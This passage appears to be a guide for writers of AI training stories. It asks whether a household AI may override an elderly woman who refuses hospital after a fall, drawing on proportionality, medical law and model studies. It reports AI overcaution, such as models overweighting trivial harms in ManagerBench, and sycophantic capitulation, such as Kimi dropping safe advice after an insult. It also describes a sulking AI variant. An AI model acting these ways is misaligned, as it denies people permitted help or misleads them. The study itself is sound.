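Intrusion is in points, and one point is the nuisance of a single unwanted phone call. Saving the woman's life counts for 1,000 points. If an option would save her in a share s of the cases where she has a bleed, and costs c points of intrusion, its net value is:

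0.03 × s × 1,000 − c

| Option | Saves her if she has a bleed | Intrusion | Can she undo it? | Net value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lock the front door overnight | 0% | 20 | Only in the morning | −20 | Fails suitability |
| Phone her in the morning | 10% | 1 | Yes | 2 | Passes, but does little |
| Check on her every hour | 50% | 4 | Yes | 11 | Passes |
| Put her through to a nurse, then check every hour | 60% | 5 | Yes | 13 | Passes, with the best score |
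| Have a neighbour stay the night | 60% | 10 | Mostly | 8 | Fails necessity |
| Tell her daughter against her wishes | 60% | 30 | No | −12 | Fails necessity |
| Call an ambulance against her will | 80% | 60 | Partly | −36 | Fails fair balance |

Every option here has the legitimate aim of keeping her alive. If the AI called the ambulance so that its manufacturer could show a court that it had done something, the same act would fail the first step, which requires a legitimate aim.

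Using the neighbour fails the necessity test because the nurse and the hourly checks protect her equally well and, on these assumptions, bother her less. If she is fond of the neighbour and hates being woken, the ranking could easily reverse, which is a good reason for the AI to ask her.

The ambulance passes the necessity step, since nothing gentler works as well. It fails only on balance. Sending ambulances to 1,000 women like her would save 24 of the 30 who have a bleed, which is six more than the nurse and the checks would save. That comes to about 167 unwanted ambulances for each extra life. Plenty of people would think this a good bargain, and small changes to the assumptions support them:

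| Assumption changed | Nurse and hourly checks | Ambulance against her will |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | −36 |
| The nurse and the checks never save her | −5 | −36 |
| The risk of a bleed is 30% | 175 | 180 |
| Saving her life counts for 10,000 points | 175 | 180 |
| The ambulance costs only 10 points of intrusion | 13 | 14 |

Calling the ambulance would still be the worse choice if the checks turned out to be useless, but it becomes the better one if the risk rises a lot, to more than about 28%. So if she starts vomiting and becomes drowsy, the AI has a much stronger reason to press her to go. The answer also depends on how much she would mind the ambulance, which she knows far better than the AI does.

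The AI shouldn't recite any of this to her. The writer can use the sums to find out which fact decides the scene, and then make sure the reader learns it.

### When the sum always favours rescue

The row that values her life at 10,000 points shows a problem with the whole method. The original figure made her life worth 1,000 nuisance calls, which most people would call far too low. But raising it makes the AI send the ambulance at a risk of only 3%.

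In general, the AI overrides her when p × Δs × V > Δc, where p is the risk, Δs is how much more likely the override is to save her than the best option she accepts, V is the value of her life, and Δc is the extra intrusion. With the assumed numbers, this happens once V passes about 9,200. For any real risk and any finite intrusion, a high enough V leads the AI to override her. Because death is about the worst thing that can happen to someone, this rule will tend to favour overriding people in the decisions where a refusal matters most to them. An AI that only weighs expected harm therefore drifts into hard paternalism, even if nobody designed it to, and a cautious designer who sets V high speeds this up.

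Giving her refusal more weight only postpones the problem, because a big enough danger will still outweigh it. The usual reply is that consent should be a constraint, not one more factor to weigh. Nozick called such limits "side constraints" in 1974. The AI first removes every option that she has validly refused, then picks the best of what is left. It removes the ambulance before scoring anything, whether V is 1,000 or a million.

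Arneson's charge of fanaticism still applies to a strict constraint. A defender of the constraint can make an exception for trivial intrusions, such as the hall light, without also permitting the ambulance, because the exception depends on the size of the intrusion, not the size of the danger.

A harder objection is that the AI can't be certain her refusal is valid. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that she is too confused to decide. If it multiplies that chance by an enormous harm, it will again conclude that it should call the ambulance. English law avoids this because its standard, the balance of probabilities, doesn't change with the stakes, and the AI's standard shouldn't either.

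On the assumed numbers, the constraint leads to six more deaths among every 1,000 women who refuse. It still seems the better rule for a protective AI character, because the AI's numbers are guesses and a company that sells the same model to a million households would in effect be choosing V for all of them. Under this rule, the AI uses proportionality to choose among the options that she hasn't refused, and to decide what it may do when there is no valid refusal, for example because she is unconscious.

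### A robot that had to choose

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a robot that had to make a similar choice. It reminded patients to take their medication, and if a patient refused, it either accepted the refusal or notified a carer.

In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson start from duties that other duties can override. They score each action on how far it satisfies or violates each duty, from −1 to +1 for preventing harm and for respecting autonomy, and from −2 to +2 for doing good. If a patient refuses a drug that prevents some harm, reporting the refusal scores +1 on preventing harm and −1 on respecting autonomy, and keeping quiet scores the reverse.

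The Andersons didn't write the rule for weighing these scores. They gave a learning program cases in which ethicists agree on the right answer, and it found a rule that fits them all. With Δ for how much better notifying scores than not notifying, the robot notifies a carer if:

- Δharm ≥ 1, or
- Δbenefit ≥ 3, or
- Δharm ≥ −1, Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1.

The robot accepts a refusal when notifying would prevent no harm, bring at most a moderate benefit, and clearly go against the patient's wishes.

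This rule builds in the drift. Its first two conditions leave out autonomy, so any harm that reaches one degree on the scale decides the outcome. In the fall case, the robot would always notify someone. The Andersons' *Scientific American* article *Robot Be Good* lists what a doctor tells the robot in advance, including the greatest harm a missed dose could cause and how long that harm would take to occur. The list doesn't include how likely the harm is, so a 3% risk could count the same as a near certainty.

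The article also assumes that the patient is a competent adult. The Andersons had earlier used the same method to obtain a rule for health workers deciding whether to challenge a patient, and that rule applied only if the patient's decision was not fully autonomous. The robot's rule leaves out this condition, which would have limited the robot to soft paternalism.

The robot's strongest measure, though, is to email someone who can come and talk to the patient, which is much milder than calling an ambulance. The Andersons also imagine a care-home robot, ETHEL, that behaves fairly well. When a resident who is busy talking says he will take his medicine later, ETHEL accepts this because the drug only makes him more comfortable. Later, when he would soon be in a lot of pain without it, she reminds him again and explains the problem, and she tells a nurse only after he ignores her. A training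 story could use the same sequence, as long as the resident could also refuse clearly and ETHEL accepted his refusal.

The Andersons think machines shouldn't make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree. Philosophers disagree about overriding a competent person's refusal, so by that standard the AI in the fall case should leave the decision to the woman.

Language models have no explicit scale of duties, and there is some evidence that they weigh harms badly. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave models 2,440 management decisions. In some, the option that met the business goal would hurt people; in others, it would only damage cheap, replaceable objects. A manager with a sense of proportion would protect the people and accept damage to the objects. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harming people 96% of the time but accepted damage to objects only 13% of the time. GPT-4o had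 the opposite problem. It accepted damage to objects 97% of the time but avoided harming people only 44% of the time.

When Simhi and colleagues asked the models directly how harmful the options were, their answers agreed with people's. So the models gave trivial harms too much weight even though they could recognise them as trivial. A larger benefit also had little effect on the most cautious models. Newer models may do better, but stories in which the AI always takes the safest option could encourage the same fault. Some stories should show the AI letting a small harm happen. For example, the AI could say nothing when the woman eats a yoghurt two days past its date.

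### Reversibility and the power grid

One transcript in Anthropic's training data shows a different way to grade interventions. It is a "difficult advice" transcript, in which a user brings Claude a dilemma, and Kutasov and colleagues picked it at random for publication.

The user looks after cybersecurity for a power grid. Staff must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network, because in 2019 an automated response cut off 47,000 customers by mistake. Attackers now exploit the approval delay, and in one recent attack they took over three control nodes before anyone approved a defence. The user asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%.

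Claude declines to name a figure. It says the answer depends on details of the grid it doesn't have, and that operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should be involved. It suggests replacing the single limit with tiers. The system could take easily reversible, low-impact measures at once, take moderate ones while notifying staff, and wait for human approval before doing anything that might seriously disrupt supply. Claude also recommends finding out what went wrong in 2019, and having staff authorise plans for particular kinds of attack in advance to speed up approval.

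A household AI could use similar tiers. Turning on the hall light would belong in the first tier, and looking up tonight's waiting times could go in the middle one, with the AI telling the woman as it starts. Phone calls would belong in the last tier. Any permission she gave before the fall would correspond to an authorised plan.

The transcript is less helpful on two points. First, Claude is only an adviser there and can leave others to set the limit, but the AI in the fall case must either act or not act, so it has a threshold even if it never states one. Second, doing nothing can also be irreversible. Someone who wants to force the woman into hospital could argue that she can forgive the AI tomorrow only if she is alive. Reversibility is a good reason to start with the checks, because the AI can still call for help later. But if she stops responding, waiting becomes the irreversible choice,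 and the same reasoning supports calling at once.

### Danger to other people

Nobody can refuse protection on someone else's behalf, so consent is a much weaker constraint when other people are in danger. Mill allowed compulsion to prevent harm to others. Suppose the woman is dizzy after her fall and says she will drive to her sister's. Her right to risk her own life doesn't extend to risking the lives of other people on the road.

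The four-part test still applies. The AI should first offer to order a taxi or to ask the sister to come over. If the woman picks up her keys anyway, it can tell her it will ring the police if she drives off, and then ring them if she does. Under Wertheimer's account, this isn't a threat, because she has no right to put other drivers in that danger, so the call wouldn't leave her worse off than she ought to be.

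The leading legal case on telling others about a danger is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969, a student, Prosenjit Poddar, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else. The case also shows that reporting a danger to the authorities doesn't always protect the person at risk.

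AI companies may not have the same duty. In TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, the law professor Bryan Choi says that under current law a chatbot doesn't have the "special relationship" that a therapist has with a patient. Chinmayi Sharma, another law professor, adds that AI companies lack the licence and the training in assessing threats that therapists have.

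The lawsuit concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, but didn't tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to a Canadian minister that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police, so that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account today.

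OpenAI's policy is now to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Trained staff review a case before the company refers it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026. The company gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of the people it reported were dangerous. It plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

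Anthropic also reports users. Police arrested a woman after the company's reviewers passed on her conversation with Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. Anthropic's privacy policy permits disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. On December 3, 2026, 21 American prosecutors asked AI companies to go further and refer serious threats involving firearms to the police or mental health crisis teams, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

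False alarms make this harder for a company than for a therapist. In an invented example, one user in a million is planning an attack, and a detector catches 90% of planners and wrongly flags one harmless user in a thousand. Among a million users, it would flag about 1,000 harmless people and probably the one planner. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) supports a law that would require companies to report serious threats, but concedes that a police visit can startle people and escalate into serious harm. It recommends that experts screen the cases first, which in practice serves as a necessity step.

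For people who may harm themselves, companies rely more on consent. In an earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional alternative, in which an adult user names another adult whom the company may alert. If the system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may contact this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason but not what the user wrote. The user can remove the contact at any time.

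This is a good model for a protective AI character because the person chooses the contact, is told about the alert beforehand and keeps most of their privacy. But it protects only people who set it up, and someone in crisis may struggle to do so, as Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*.

Teenagers have less say, since OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their accounts. But *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that these alerts didn't work. Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT* reports that the nonprofit Common Sense Media found the alerts often came late or not at all when teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A company can have a proportionate policy and still fail to protect the people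 its detector misses.

In the fall case, only the woman is at risk, so the AI needs her permission to tell her daughter. It can make the request easier to accept by offering to share only a little: "May I tell her you've had a fall and you're staying at home? I won't say anything else." Even when the AI may tell someone without consent, as with the car, it should pass on only what they need. The police need to know that a dizzy woman is driving and which way she went, but not what medicines she takes or when she has fallen before.

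### Ending the intervention

A protective measure that is proportionate at first can become overreach within days. Williamson's humanoids never withdraw a protection once they have introduced it. A household AI could do the same on a small scale if one night of checks became a permanent routine because nobody cancelled it.

The checks should stop when their burden outweighs their expected benefit. If the risk that she has an undetected bleed drops to 0.5% by the following evening, a second night of hourly checks would, on the assumed numbers, have an expected benefit of 0.005 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 2.5 points and a burden of 4. The AI could offer her a single call in the morning instead.

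A story can prepare for this by having the AI name the end point when it proposes the measure: "I'll check on you every hour until breakfast, and then I'll stop." At breakfast, the story should show the AI telling her that the checks are over, switching off the bedroom microphone it had turned on to hear her answers, and letting the neighbour know that he no longer needs to keep his phone by the bed. If there is a reason to continue, such as a new headache, the AI has to give that reason and ask her again.

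The reason for acting without someone's consent can end while the AI is still acting. Suppose the AI calls an ambulance because she has stopped answering, and five minutes later she wakes up, knows where she is, understands what has happened and says she doesn't want to go. She can now answer for herself, so the AI should tell her that the crew is on its way and why it called them, and ring the dispatcher to report that she is awake and refusing. It should also say that it still thinks the crew should look at her, since passing out makes a bleed more likely. If the crew comes, she can talk to them at the door and decide whether to let them in.

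## Accepting a refusal without neglecting the person

After the woman in the fall case refuses to go to hospital, neither a respectful AI nor an indifferent one calls an ambulance. They differ in what they do for the rest of the night. Doctors, nurses and drug workers often look after people who have turned down their main recommendation, and a writer can learn from how they do it.

### What a refusal cancels

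Neglect means failing to do something one owes a person, so anyone who accuses the AI of neglect has to show what it owed her and didn't do. If her refusal is valid, the AI no longer owes her the ambulance. But she has said nothing about talking to a nurse, keeping a phone within reach or having someone check on her at two in the morning, so the AI still owes her whatever help of that kind it owed her before she refused.

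This is easy to forget, because a carer who has just lost an argument tends to treat one refusal as a refusal of everything.

A critic might object that some failures to help are wrong whatever the other person says. If a man drowning beside a pier shouts "Leave me!" to a bystander who has a lifebelt, nearly everyone would want the bystander to throw it. But, as at Mill's bridge, the bystander has no time to find out what the man really wants, whereas the AI has all evening to find out what the woman wants. Throwing the lifebelt also forces nothing on the man, who can ignore it, while the woman can't ignore strangers who carry her out of her house.

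A closer comparison is a patient who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. The doctor could save the patient's life and doesn't, yet few people would call this neglect. In many countries, giving the blood anyway would be assault.

Even if nobody can release others from a duty to save their life, as the critic could still insist, that duty doesn't permit every means of saving it. The AI would still have a strong reason to save the woman, but it couldn't have her carried off to do so. On this view, it should keep looking for acceptable ways to protect her, and it may regret that the most effective way wasn't one of them. This is probably a better way for a writer to imagine the character than as someone whose duty has lapsed.

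The lifebelt is also a good model for what the AI should do next. The AI can keep putting help within her reach as long as she is free not to take it.

### The duty to explain what refusing means

In medicine, a patient's refusal can end one of the doctor's duties but create another. The Supreme Court of California's *Truman v. Thomas* (1980) concerned Rena Truman, who died of cervical cancer at 30. Her family doctor, Claude Thomas, saw her frequently for years but never gave her a smear test, which would probably have found the tumour in time. Thomas testified that he had told her she needed one, and that at least twice she had refused because she couldn't afford it. He had offered to let her pay later. "We are not enforcers, we are advisors," he said. But he had not specifically told her what could happen if she went without the test.

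Truman's children sued, and the court ruled by four votes to three that the jury should have considered whether Thomas had a duty to explain the danger. When a patient declines a test, even a risk-free one, the doctor must tell her about any risks of declining that a reasonable person would want to know before deciding. Lawyers call this informed refusal. Thomas argued that patients who reject advice should ask about the consequences themselves, but the majority answered that these patients know no more about medicine than those who accept it.

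The children had also argued that a doctor who fails to perform the test is liable for the result. The Supreme Court of California rejected this because the decision belongs to the patient. So Thomas was right that he wasn't an enforcer, but he may not have advised the patient well enough.

The dissenting judges warned that doctors would spend most of their day explaining tests to healthy people. An AI has plenty of time to explain, but the woman's patience is still limited. If she says no before the AI has mentioned her blood thinner, it should explain that risk once and then accept her answer.

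### Patients who leave hospital early

Between 1% and 2% of hospital patients leave before their doctors think they should. Hospitals call this discharge against medical advice, and some now prefer the term "patient-directed discharge".

Tan, Feng and colleagues (2020) studied nearly 20 million American admissions in *Association of Hospital Discharge Against Medical Advice With Readmission and In-Hospital Mortality* and found that leaving against medical advice was associated with about twice the odds of returning within 30 days. The odds of dying in hospital within 30 days were 20% lower, but that figure doesn't include people who died at home.

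Evidence on deaths over a longer period is mixed. *Readmission Rates of Patients Discharged against Medical Advice* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2011) compared 328 patients who left a Vancouver hospital against advice with 328 who left with approval. A later review, *Why Do Patients Leave against Medical Advice?*, gives the death rates after a year as 6.7% for those who left against advice and 2.4% for the others. But about a third of those who left against advice were homeless, compared with 11% of the others, so leaving early may explain only part of the gap.

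The link between leaving hospital against medical advice and later death seems to depend heavily on age. Alagappan, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *How does discharge against medical advice affect risk of mortality*, followed 26,187 patients from an Edinburgh hospital, of whom 3% left against advice. Among those under about 33, patients who left against advice died at 2.6 times the rate of the rest. The gap appeared only two to five years later, and many of the deaths were linked to drugs, mental illness or injury, so the shortened stay probably wasn't the direct cause. Among patients over 66, the study's model implies that those who left against advice died at about half the rate of the others. Alagappan and colleagues suggest that only the fitter patients in this group were able to leave.

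The woman is 74, but this result shouldn't reassure her much, because the patients in Edinburgh had already been admitted and examined, and nobody has examined her.

*High Rates of Patient Directed Discharge Associated with Incomplete Treatment and Rehospitalization* covers 1,645 people with serious infections from injecting opioids, 28% of whom left hospital early. Of those who left early, only 7% had finished their antibiotics, compared with 60% of the others, and 64% left without any plan for finishing them. These patients had refused to stay in hospital, but it seems unlikely that so many had also refused to take tablets at home.

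Patients in that study were less likely to leave if they received medication for their addiction or saw an addiction specialist. This suggests that some left because of something the hospital could have treated, such as withdrawal, though it doesn't prove that better care would have kept them there.

### Harm reduction and the dignity of risk

Harm reduction is the practice of making a dangerous activity safer for someone who won't give it up. It became widespread in the 1980s, when HIV was spreading through shared needles and health workers began giving out clean ones without requiring people to stop injecting. Studies of needle programmes have generally found fewer infections, without the increase in drug use that opponents predicted.

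A similar objection applies to the fall case, because the AI makes it easier for the woman to refuse hospital by making it safer for her to stay at home. But withholding that help to make hospital look better would put pressure on her.

Harm reduction offers ways to help someone who takes a risk, but it doesn't explain why the risk might be worth taking. Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, addressed this in a 1972 essay on "the dignity of risk". He had visited services in Scandinavia that let disabled people travel, work and form relationships with much less supervision than in American institutions. He argued that ordinary life involves risk, and that protecting people from all of it can take away their dignity and stop them from developing.

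Critics point out that the phrase is easy to abuse. An understaffed care home can leave a resident to struggle alone and call it dignity. The idea also gives no guidance on how much risk is too much, or on what to do when someone can't judge the danger. Perske was writing about the risks of ordinary life, which are very different from a possible bleed inside the skull.

The first criticism matters most for a training story, because an AI could use the same excuse. Perske wanted people to have support while they took risks, so a writer who borrows the phrase should be able to point to the support in the scene.

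### The night after the fall

Here is one way the night could go. It is a Wednesday, and the woman has heard the warning and said no.

- **9 p.m.** The AI says, "All right, no ambulance. I still think you should go. Would you talk to a nurse?" She agrees, mostly to end the conversation. The nurse also thinks she should go to hospital. When she refuses again, the nurse lists the signs that would mean she needs help at once, and tells her not to take ibuprofen, which can make bleeding worse.
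- **9.30 p.m.** The AI asks whether it may call an ambulance if she stops answering or gets badly confused. "If I'm out cold or talking rubbish, yes," she says. "Not if I'm just cross." It offers to check on her every hour. She bargains it down to every hour until midnight, then at two, four and six.
- **10 p.m.** Her head is sore and she reaches for the ibuprofen out of habit. The AI reminds her what the nurse said, and she takes paracetamol instead.
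- **11 p.m.** She asks for help with a crossword. They get all but two of the clues. The AI doesn't mention the hospital.
- **Midnight.** The AI suggests that she sleep on the sofa, to avoid the stairs. She wants her own bed. It turns on the landing light and asks her to take her phone up with her.
- **2 a.m.** It wakes her and asks what day it is. She says Wednesday, which it was when she went to bed. It asks where she is and what happened to her head, and she answers both questions clearly and with some irritation. It lets her go back to sleep.
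- **4 a.m. and 6 a.m.** She wakes easily and gets the day right.
- **8 a.m.** The AI tells her that the checks are over. It adds that a bleed can still show itself days later, reminds her of the signs, and offers to book an appointment with her doctor. She accepts.

In this version, she refuses the ambulance, the nurse's advice, the hourly checks and the sofa. Each time, the AI drops only what she refused and either offers something else or continues with what she has already accepted.

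The AI should ask her again about going to hospital if she develops any symptom on the nurse's list: vomiting, a worse headache, slurred speech, weakness on one side or being hard to wake. It should tell her what has changed when it asks. If she can't answer, it already has her permission to call. She can also raise the subject herself at any time. The AI shouldn't ask again just because it is worried or because her son phones to say that she ought to go.

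The wrong answer at two in the morning is worth including. A nervous AI would treat it as confusion and call an ambulance, while a careless one would ignore it. Asking two more questions is enough to find out whether an ambulance is needed.

The AI also doesn't bring up the loose rug that tripped her, the possibility of a care home or how frightened her daughter would be. It could mention the rug once, in the morning.

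She might have refused the checks as well, and told the AI to stop listening until breakfast. The AI should then explain that it won't know if she collapses, ask her to keep the phone by the bed, and do as she says. To an observer this would look almost exactly like neglect, but she knows what she has given up, and the AI will answer as soon as she calls.

### A version that sulks and a version that goes silent

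In the sulking version, the AI follows the same timetable. At eleven, when she asks about the crossword, it says it thought she wanted to be left in peace. At two, it says only "Day?" and then "Fine." At breakfast, it tells her she was lucky.

A log of the night would look nearly perfect, since every check took place on time. But the woman has learned that the AI becomes unpleasant to live with when she refuses its advice. The next time she falls, she may agree to something she doesn't want, or she may not tell the AI about the fall at all. The AI's sulking therefore makes her less safe as well as less happy. A model trained on the story might also learn the resentment, as the spreadsheet experiment suggests.

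In the silent version, the AI says, "I respect your decision," and then nothing until morning. This is neglect, even if she wakes up perfectly well, because the AI never offered her the nurse, the checks or the phone. She hadn't refused any of them, and offering them would have taken almost no effort. A reader could easily take this version for the most respectful of the three, since the AI breaks no promise and ignores no instruction.

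After a refusal, an AI character may silently withdraw help the person didn't refuse. An editor can catch this by listing what the person refused and checking whether any other help disappeared. Sulking is harder to catch because the AI keeps helping but is less warm. It helps to compare how the AI talks to the person about something unrelated, such as a crossword, before and after the refusal.

### Keeping the warning after accepting the no

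Accepting her refusal changes what the AI does, but it shouldn't change what the AI believes about her head injury. Suppose she snaps, "Don't be ridiculous, it's a bump," and the AI replies, "You're right, it's probably nothing to worry about." That reply sounds gracious, but it withdraws a true warning because she was annoyed. If she later feels worse, she may remember that even the AI thought she was fine.

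Kimi-K2.6 dropped safe advice after an insult that it apparently took as a rejection. *Story Imprinting* attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rather than to malice. A story in which the AI drops its opinion to avoid conflict would reinforce that tendency.

The AI can still change its opinion when the evidence changes, but not because she is irritated. If she asks at four in the morning whether it still thinks she should have gone, it can say, "I do, but I'm less worried than I was at nine, because you've been fine for seven hours."

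A model can also state a warning while acting as if it hadn't given one. *Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) describes a version of this. Across 900 sessions, 300 for each of three models, the study presented a short conversation in which a distressed user feels looked down on and asks for a luxury item, a famous partner, or appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery to fix it. Coders recorded whether each reply said that the request wouldn't solve the user's real problem, and whether it helped the user pursue it anyway.

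| Model | Said it wouldn't help | Helped the user pursue it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.6 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 | 96% | 99% |

Lee calls it "adaptive capitulation" when a reply sympathises with the user about an unfair world, then treats the unfairness as a reason to supply what it has just advised against. In one example, Grok tells the user that people "look down on excuses, not scales" and provides a meal plan and the costs of drugs and surgery.

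These users were asking for something, whereas the woman is turning something down, so the results don't apply directly to her. The 900 sessions also came from only three scripts, each repeated 100 times per model. Some of what the study counts as failure looks like respect for a choice. An adult can hear that a handbag won't make people kinder and still want help choosing one. Claude never gave that help. In the handbag conversations it averaged about four questions per reply, which has some of the faults of overreach. Lee also criticises this as harmful to the user's autonomy.

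The AI can keep helping the woman as long as its help doesn't contradict its warning. It can help her to bed after advising her to go to hospital, because it hasn't pretended that bed is as safe. But if she asks for a large brandy to help her sleep, and the AI just sympathises about her evening and cheerfully tells her which cupboard it's in, it is no longer taking its own warning seriously. It should first say that alcohol could hide the signs they are watching for, and then let her decide.

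### A lean towards doing nothing

Most of this advice tells the AI to hold back, which could be a problem because some models already seem to favour inaction. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting, was stronger in the models they tested than in people.

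*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four experiments. The first compared four models with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, and the models were more likely than the people to endorse doing nothing, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The bias persisted when the researchers reworded the dilemmas or used everyday problems from an internet forum. The last experiment looked for the cause by comparing versions of Llama 3.1, and found the bias in the version trained as a chatbot but not in the one that had only been pretrained or the one trained on data from psychology experiments. So ordinary post-training may teach a model to hold back even before anyone adds stories that praise restraint.

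Later work found large differences between models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents each of 218 dilemmas in two versions, so that doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend is ready to end its suffering. In the first version the friend will act only if the driver agrees, and in the second the friend will act unless the driver objects. A model that declines to intervene in both versions can't be basing its choice on what should happen to the deer.

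Across 13 models, this happened in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it in 18% and Grok 4.3 in 12%. Within a model family, larger models did it less than smaller ones. The researchers had chosen dilemmas on which moral theories conflict, and the rates were much lower on a random selection. Some models also had the opposite fault. Gemini 2.0 Flash stepped in both times in 23% of the dilemmas.

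Part of the measured bias may come from the word "no", because doing nothing always meant answering "no" in this test. A model biased towards that word would therefore appear to prefer inaction. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten models and found that the largest apparent yes-no biases came almost entirely from the answer word and the order of the options. The largest was a strong bias towards "no" in Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning turned off. Cheung and colleagues had also found a bias towards "no", but they reported it separately from omission bias, so the word probably doesn't explain everything.

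Nobody has tested whether stories about restraint make omission bias worse. The worry is reasonable because in most such stories the AI respects the person by not doing something, and a model could learn to hold back without learning to respect the person.

Writers can break that link by borrowing the two-version design and including both versions in a collection, so that the stories have the woman's decision in common rather than the AI's inaction. In the usual fall case, the AI respects her refusal by not calling an ambulance. In a mirrored version, a fall detector has already called one, and she says she doesn't want it. Now the AI has to act on her refusal by ringing the dispatcher, explaining that she is awake and has declined, and asking what they need to hear from her. A model that had learned only to do nothing would let the ambulance come.

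How the AI reasons on the page may also matter. Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on eight of the models, which had answered with inaction in both versions 30% of the time on average. Asking them to state a moral principle before answering cut this to 21%, and asking them to think step by step cut it to 14%. Making them give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised it to 40%. The two helpful prompts also made models somewhat more likely to intervene in both versions, so they didn't simply remove the bias.

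These were instructions to finished models, and training on stories could work differently. But they give a writer some reason to have the AI think about what the woman needs and what she has decided before it settles on doing nothing. If the AI decides to hold back first and looks for reasons afterward, it may choose respect for her autonomy because that reason is convenient.

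## How such stories turn dilemmas into easy lessons

On the numbers assumed for the fall case, accepting refusals leads to six more deaths among every 1,000 women. In the version of the night where the woman does her crossword and books a doctor's appointment at breakfast, everything turns out well, so a reader could easily conclude that accepting her refusal carried no risk. Leaving that risk out of the story makes a hard decision look easy.

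### Dilemmas and what they leave behind

In a moral dilemma, someone ought to do each of two things and can do either, but can't do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* adds the condition that neither duty overrides the other. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. This case fails the condition, because keeping people safe clearly matters more than returning the weapon. The case of Jean-Paul Sartre's student is a better candidate. He wanted to fight the Germans, who had killed his brother, but he was his mother's only consolation.

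Kant and Mill both assumed that a sound moral theory would never produce a true dilemma. Bernard Williams thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), and he challenged their assumption in his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency". When we discover that one of two conflicting beliefs is false, we drop it, but Williams argued that a duty can still have a claim on us after we act on the one it conflicts with.

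There is a logical argument against true dilemmas. Suppose the AI ought to get the woman to a scanner and also ought to respect her refusal. If two duties always combine into a duty to do both, the AI has a duty to do something impossible, and nobody can have such a duty. Williams escaped the contradiction by denying that duties combine in this way. Beirlaen finds this too crude in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, and lets duties combine only when it is possible to fulfil them together.

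Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that dilemmas don't make a moral code inconsistent. A set of rules is consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world, even if the rules sometimes conflict in ours. As Patricia Greenspan explains, Marcus also thought a code needs a further principle that people should avoid situations where its rules conflict. The AI could follow that principle at breakfast by asking the woman what she would want it to do if she fell again.

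Moral residue is what a person still has to regret or make good after making even the best available choice. Williams and Marcus used it as evidence that dilemmas are real. Sartre's student would feel equally guilty whether he left his mother or stayed at home, and the guilt seems appropriate either way. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, he does wrong whatever he chooses.

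Critics reply that he may have reason to feel regret but not guilt. An army medic who has to amputate a leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the soldier's pain but has done nothing wrong. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) accepts that someone who justifiably breaks an obligation may still owe an explanation, an apology or compensation, but denies that this shows a true dilemma unless the person also deserves blame. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed.

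That step is fairly easy to supply in the fall case. The AI wanted the woman to go to hospital because she might die, and she might still die after it accepts her refusal.

If a valid refusal settles what the AI should do, the fall case has a right answer and isn't a true dilemma. Someone who thinks that nothing can override the duty to save a life would call it a true dilemma. On either view, the choice leaves a moral residue, and a story needs to show it.

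### Five ways to remove the difficulty

Writers usually make a hard choice easy by changing the facts until the two duties no longer conflict, or by telling the reader what to think. In the fall case, they could do it like this:

- The woman comes round. At ten she puts down her crossword and says, "You were right. Call them."
- The danger proves false. Her doctor sends her for a scan the next day, it shows nothing, and she and the AI joke about all the fuss.
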